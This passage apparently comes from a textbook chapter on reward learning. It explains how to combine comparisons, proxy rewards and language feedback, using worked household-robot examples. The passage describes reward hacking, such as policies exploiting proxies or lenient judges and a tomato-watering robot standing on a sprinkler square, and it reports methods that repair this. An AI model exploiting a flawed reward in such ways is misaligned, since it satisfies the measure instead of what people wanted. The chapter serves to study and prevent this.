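The direct tests provide little evidence about bias, because the simulated errors were mostly random and the user study didn't measure systematic ones. The table below therefore combines their results with findings from other work. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), for example, notes that order effects in comparisons are hard to diagnose unless researchers vary the order or model the effect explicitly. The table shows tendencies across quite different tasks, so a source that looks worse in one row may still be the better choice for a particular job.

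| | Pairwise comparisons | Proxy reward | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | Seconds or minutes per label, but hundreds of labels for a simple robot task and tens of thousands for a chatbot | One formula or measurement, followed by rounds of testing and adjustment | One sentence per remark, or a document that a model can apply many times |
| Most information in one item | 1 bit | log₂ of the number of behaviours that the possible proxies produce in training | log₂ of the number of things the person might have said |
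| Coverage of unseen situations | Only through features on which the options shown differed | Little or none for features absent from the training setting | Can cover things nobody has shown the learner, if it knows the words |
| Typical noise | Slips, especially on close pairs | Measurement error and random verifier errors | Loose wording and inconsistent readings |
| Typical bias | Favouring length, style or agreement, and missing subtle errors | Omitted features, designers' shared habits and systematic verifier errors | Omissions, misunderstood words and the preferences of the judge |
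| Behaviour under optimisation | True quality rises, then falls as the policy exploits the reward model's errors | Reliable gains with an exact checker that measures the right thing, collapse with some exploitable ones | With rubrics, policies meet the easy criteria and exploit lenient judges |

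## Combining comparisons, proxy rewards and language

The three sources cover different parts of the reward and go wrong in different ways, so a learner can often gain more from a second source than from more data of the first kind. Jeon and colleagues give a rule for combining them. Each piece of feedback has a probability under each candidate reward function r, and the learner multiplies these probabilities:

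P(all the feedback | r) = P(first item | r) × P(second item | r) × …

Each factor is the choice formula with its own set of options, grounding and β. The rule assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that if the true reward were known, a mistake in one item would provide no information about whether another was mistaken.

In the household example, one comparison multiplied the odds that a = 4 by 7.4, raising the robot's belief from 0.5 to 0.881. Suppose a designer who has never seen the label then tunes a proxy in the room with the rug and writes a = 4. The proxy multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to one, which raises the belief to 0.982.

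If the designer copied the person's answer into the reward function, the proxy would agree with the label whatever the true value of a. The proxy then has probability 1 under both candidates, so the robot's belief stays at 0.881. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that the designer copied the answer, its belief rises to 0.925.

A second source can help more if it covers a different part of the reward. When the owner said, "Keep off the paint," the robot's belief that b = 4 rose to 0.805, allowing for a 20% chance that it had misunderstood the word. If the robot treats that sentence as evidence about the paint only, its belief that a and b are both 4 rises from 0.25 to 0.881 × 0.805 = 0.709. Two independent pieces of evidence about the rug would have raised it only to 0.982 × 0.5 = 0.491.

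### Errors that two sources share

Two sources can share an error even when neither is copied from the other. Suppose the person who likes tidy routes and doesn't mind about the rug supplies both the label and the proxy. Each time, the habit leads them round the rug with probability 73%. Both items therefore favour a = 4 in 53% of cases, and in those cases the robot becomes 98.2% sure of the wrong answer. A model that treats slips as independent gives this outcome a probability of only 1.4%.

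A second source of evidence about the reward corrects a bias in the first only if it doesn't share that bias. Checking a reward model against a language-model judge may not correct a bias towards long answers, because both tend to favour them. A program that runs code against tests has faults too, but it doesn't favour long answers.

### Narrowing the reward step by step

Jeon and colleagues applied the rule to a robot arm, using a proxy reward, a physical improvement and comparisons. A person makes an improvement by correcting the robot's path, for example by pushing the arm, and the learner treats this as a comparison in which the person preferred the new path to the old one. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that people make no mistakes, so each piece of evidence rules out every reward function that contradicts it.

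In the household robot example, a proxy that leads the robot on a 2-minute detour round the rug gives a rough lower limit on the rug penalty, leaving only reward functions with a above 2. It gives no evidence about the paint penalty, b, because the test room had no paint. When the robot later heads through wet paint, its owner pushes it onto a path that takes 3 minutes longer, and this improvement leaves only values of b above 3. Finally, she says in a comparison that she would rather have the robot cross the rug than make a 5-minute detour, which sets an upper limit of 5 on a.

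This simplified version is easy to compute but fragile. One wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward function, and two contradictory answers rule out every reward function.

### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* presents a method called preference-based reward repair, for designers who have a proxy that is mostly right but leads to bad behaviour when a policy maximises it. The method keeps the proxy and learns a correction from comparisons:

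repaired reward = proxy reward + g,

where g is a neural network that gives a correction for each step the system takes. Learning g may take fewer labels than learning the whole reward, since only a few steps may need correcting.

#### Which pairs people see

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current repaired reward. It then collects runs of this policy and of a reference policy, and requests comparisons between one run from each. The reference policy might imitate a few examples of human driving. If the trained policy exploits the proxy, the contrast with ordinary behaviour makes this easy to notice.

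#### The three-part loss

Write g(A) for the total correction over a run A. The correction network trains to reduce

loss = preference loss
+ λ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs that the proxy ranked correctly
+ λ × average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly.

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the repaired reward. The second discourages changes where the proxy ranks a pair of runs as people do. The third applies where the proxy ranks them differently, and it favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better run's. In the experiments, λ was 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so the second and third parts lost influence as labels accumulated.

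The third part is included because comparisons alone don't determine which score to change. Suppose the household robot's proxy has b = 0, and the robot must choose between a 3-minute route through wet paint and a 5-minute dry route. The proxy scores them −3 and −5, but the owner prefers the dry one. Subtracting 4 from the paint route's score has the same effect on the preference loss as adding 4 to the dry route's score.

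Now suppose there is also a 4-minute dry route that nobody has compared with anything. If training lowered the paint route to −7, the robot picks this new route, which is the best of the three. If training instead raised the 5-minute route to −1, the robot keeps taking that one.

This happened in a grid where a robot has to water tomatoes. Trained with the usual loss alone, the policy learned to visit the few tomatoes that the reference policy watered and to ignore the others.

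#### Results

They tested the method on four simulated tasks with known faults in the proxy:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot stands on a sprinkler square | 361 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramps | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts too much weight on the cost of treatment | 1,521 |
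| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost, so strict rules stay when infections are low | 6,241 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to much better policies than rewards learned from scratch with the same number of labels, except in the traffic task, where they were about equal. From then on, no competing method did significantly better than the repaired rewards. In the tomato task, a reward learned from scratch still led the robot to stay on one tomato square after about 1,800 labels. The labels had shown that visiting more tomato squares was better, but the learned reward gave points for every moment spent on a square, even though only the first visit waters the plant.

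The proxy seems to provide most of the advantage. Replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one made little difference, but replacing the proxy with a random network kept the method from reaching near-optimal performance on the tomato task. The method also worked with proxies that scored good behaviour too low, although the tomato task then required more labels.

The researchers also prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free labels on every relevant pair and doesn't guarantee that the policy is the best possible. If the proxy reward for the best option is far too low, the robot may never try that option, in which case no comparison would reveal the mistake.

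All the labels in the main experiments came from a program with access to the true reward, with errors added according to the Bradley–Terry model. Doubling this noise, which lowers the chance of a correct label from 90% to 75%, for example, reduced performance on the tomato task. A person spending one minute on each label would need 104 hours to label the 6,241 pairs in a single round on the lockdown task, although those pairs reuse only 158 runs. The experiments show that repairing a proxy takes fewer labels than starting from scratch, but they don't show that a person could do it in a few hours.

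### Starting from a prior reward

*Residual Reward Models* also adds a learned correction to an existing reward. It derives the method by assuming that the true reward follows a normal distribution around the existing one, with standard deviation σ. The most probable reward is then the one that minimises

preference loss + (correction)² ÷ (2σ²).

A small σ means more trust in the existing reward. In practice, the researchers replaced the squared penalty with a fixed limit of −1 to 1 on each correction. Unlike inverse reward design, the approach does not account for where the designer tested the reward and treats the reward as equally reliable in every situation.

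The researchers tried starting with simple hand-written reward rules, reward code that GPT-5 wrote from a description of the task, and rewards learned from demonstrations. The GPT-5 version combines language, proxy rewards and comparisons, since GPT-5 turns the description into a proxy reward that comparisons then correct. This version gave the best results on simulated robot-arm tasks, although the researchers had kept the best of five candidate programs.

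A starting reward also limits the damage from bad labels. The next table shows how often a simulated arm succeeded in pressing a button after training with some labels reversed.

| Starting reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Written by hand | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

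The results with real people are more limited. Five volunteers gave a total of 400 labels on a window-opening task, and the method learned faster with a starting reward than without one. The researchers also ran policies on a real arm, but they had trained these policies in simulation with simulated labels. After 600,000 training steps, the policy trained with a starting reward picked up a block and carried it to a target in 85% of attempts, while the policy trained without one never succeeded.

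This approach did poorly when the preference-based reward repair researchers tried it on the tomato task. It compared the policy's own runs with one another, and they all headed for the sprinkler. The simulated labels favoured the runs that passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction increased the reward for those squares, and the robot never explored the rest of the grid. This is compatible with the robot-arm results, because those proxies at least led the arm towards the object, so the policy's own runs included useful attempts. When a proxy leads the policy somewhere useless, its runs need to be compared with runs from another source.

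Both methods use the proxy and the comparisons together throughout training. A common alternative is to train a reward model on one source and then fine-tune it on another. In the button task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20% success, but keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction to it reached 100%. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* likewise found that learning from demonstrations and comparisons together worked better than learning from them in turn in four simulated tasks. One likely reason is that fine-tuning can erase what the model learned from the first source.

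### Reasons attached to comparisons

A comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If the large box is red and the small one blue in every comparison, a reward model can predict all the labels from colour alone. The robot then picks the wrong box when the colours change. Colour and size are unidentified in the same way as the penalty for wet paint, and more comparisons of the same kind won't separate them. A short reason, such as "because the box is larger", can separate them.

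Their method represents a robot movement as a list of numbers, φ, and uses a language model to turn the reason into another list, ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

part related to the reason = (φ · ψ ÷ |ψ|²) × ψ,

remainder = φ − part related to the reason.

Both parts contribute to the reward. Training makes the first part predict the person's choice and applies a penalty when the remainder gives the two movements different rewards. If the reason concerns size, a model that relies on colour has to put colour in the remainder, where the penalty discourages it from affecting the choice. A looser version only requires the first part to explain more of the choice than the remainder does.

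Hwang and colleagues tested this on four tasks in which a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. They then swapped the colours and measured how often models trained on camera images scored the correct movement higher.

| Training data | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from that task only | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
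| Comparisons from all four tasks | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| The same, with reasons | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons, because colour no longer predicted the answer in every task. Adding reasons removed most of the remaining errors. The gains were smaller when the models received exact positions instead of images, and in that setting reasons lowered accuracy on the pulling task from 90.7% to 86.0%.

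People don't have to explain every choice. In a version with exact positions and two tasks, accuracy on picking up the cube after the colour swap was 54.0% for a model trained on comparisons from that task only. Accuracy was 82.0% with a reason for every comparison and 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of them. Using 16 wordings of the reason raised it to 86.7%, so the method didn't depend on one particular wording.

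However, a program generated all the comparisons and reasons, and in the cube tasks, each reason named the true cause. People may give a respectable reason instead of the real one, or may not know why they chose. Someone with the tidy-route habit might sincerely say, "Because it avoids the rug," and the learner would attribute the habit to the rug with more confidence than before. Reasons help a learner choose between explanations of a preference, but they come from the same person as the preference and may share its errors.

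### A separate β for each source

The multiplication rule gives each source its own β, which determines how much weight that source gets. Ghosal and colleagues argue against using one value for every source, because some kinds of feedback are much harder to give than others. For example, people make more mistakes when steering a robot with awkward controls than when choosing between two finished paths.

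A wrong β may only stretch or shrink the learned scores when there is a single source, but when two sources disagree, the ratio between their β values can determine which one has more influence on the learned reward.

Suppose the household robot has two pieces of evidence about the rug. A careful label (true β = 1) favours the route round it, and a path steered by someone struggling with the controls (true β = 0.1) goes over it. Someone with that much difficulty picks the worse route 45% of the time, so the path should count for very little. The table shows how strongly the robot believes that a = 4 under different assumptions, given an initial belief of 0.5.

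| Assumed β for the label | Assumed β for the steered path | Belief in a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.858 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.018 |

Underestimating the label's β wastes good evidence and leaves the robot unsure. Overestimating the path's β makes it almost certain of something that the better evidence contradicts. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by an amount d, the probability that the learner assigns to that choice under the true reward is at most

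exp(−assumed β × d).

One mistake therefore counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. When people make no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting candidates however low the assumed β is. The paper concludes that a designer who can't estimate β well should err on the low side.

The household robot can estimate β for each source with a calibration task, but separate β values won't correct a bias that two sources share.

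### Which source to ask next

A learner that can ask for different kinds of feedback should prefer the most informative kind. Jeon and colleagues propose calculating how much each kind would reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. They add that the calculation can easily account for the human time each kind requires.

After one comparison about the rug, for example, the household robot could show the same two routes again or ask in words whether it may drive through the paint. A second label on the rug would provide 0.21 bits on average, down from 0.47 for the first, because the robot is already fairly sure about a. The answer about the paint would provide 0.29 bits, even with a 20% chance that the robot has linked the word "paint" to the wrong thing. A comparison between two routes that differ only in paint would provide 0.47 bits, but the robot has to be able to show wet paint. If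 the house will never contain wet paint, neither question about it is worth the owner's time.

In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons were more useful later for fine distinctions. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β, which measures how reliably a person chooses. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, so an unreliable person will often produce one that reveals little. A comparison has only two options, and the learner can pick them so that either answer is useful. Comparisons were therefore more informative at low β, even when people were equally reliable at both types of feedback.

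A wrong β can thus do harm both when the learner chooses a question and when it interprets the answer. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both asked for too few comparisons, so using the correct values to choose questions was especially important. When the default β was too high for every kind of feedback and people were best at demonstrations, the β used to interpret the answers had a significant effect. In a study with seven people, estimating β helped particularly when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback.

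No mixture is best for every task. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* varied the kind of simulated feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant. Good demonstrations alone worked best on two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons on a third, and a mixture that also included examples of bad behaviour on the fourth. Demonstrations with comparisons did consistently well, so that combination may be a reasonable default when a designer can't calculate the value of each question.

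When people can choose how to respond, their choice is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues point out that somebody who switches a robot off could have corrected its path or spoken to it instead. Their choice suggests that stopping immediately was the better response. As with silence in language, this inference is safe only if the person knew about the other options. A visitor who doesn't know that the robot understands speech may switch it off to stop even a small mistake.

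### When sources disagree

Sources of evidence sometimes only appear to disagree. Suppose a designer writes a = 0 after testing in a room without a rug, and the owner's comparisons imply a = 6. A learner that models the test room won't treat the proxy as evidence against the comparisons.

A real conflict occurs if the designer did test with a rug. Suppose the designer's proxies imply that a is near 0 and the owner's comparisons imply that it is near 6, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the two distributions gives one centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The robot is then more certain than either source alone would make it, but about a value that neither source supports. A gap this large would almost never occur if both models were right, so the robot should suspect that at least one is wrong.

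One response is to trust the source that seems more reliable. Preference-based reward repair does this by letting comparisons override the proxy where the two disagree. In tests of residual reward models, the learned correction even reversed a proxy that researchers had multiplied by −1, and the arm still reached 100% success on its task. Trusting the comparisons is right when the labels come from the true reward, as they did in these simulations. But if people's labels favour tidy routes or flattering answers, the same procedure will override a proxy that was correct.

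Averaging is simpler, but in this example it gives a = 3 again. The robot would then cross the rug to avoid a 4-minute detour, even though the penalty may be 6.

A third response is to stay uncertain by allowing for the possibility that a source is simply broken. If there is a 10% chance that the comparisons are worthless and a 30% chance that the proxies are, the odds between the two values are

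(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.7) = 3.9.

Leaving aside the small chance that both sources are worthless, the robot assigns 79% probability to values near 6 and 21% to values near 0. If the sources were equally reliable, each probability would be 50%.

In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) proposed a method for combining conflicting rewards. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, the method samples behaviour from reward functions that fit the evidence and then infers a reward from that behaviour. It needs a lot of computation and works only for linear rewards in environments small enough to list every state.

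Uncertainty changes what the robot does only if the robot can use it. A robot that thinks a is equally likely to be 0 or 6 and maximises average reward still acts as if a were 3, so it crosses the rug to avoid the 4-minute detour. But it can also work out that crossing would be 2 points worse than the detour if a is 6. Learning a first would save 1 point on average, so asking is worthwhile if it takes less than a minute. A robot that had settled on a = 3 would have no reason to ask. If nobody can answer, an uncertain robot that plans for the worst case would go round the rug.

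Asking more questions won't resolve a conflict between people who want different things. The designer may have written the proxy for the manufacturer, while the owner made the comparisons. Jeon and colleagues note that adapting to users takes control away from designers. This may be desirable for a household robot but not for a self-driving car, where designers may need to fix some limits in advance. Someone has to decide whose reward the system should learn before it can treat the proxy and the comparisons as evidence about the same reward.
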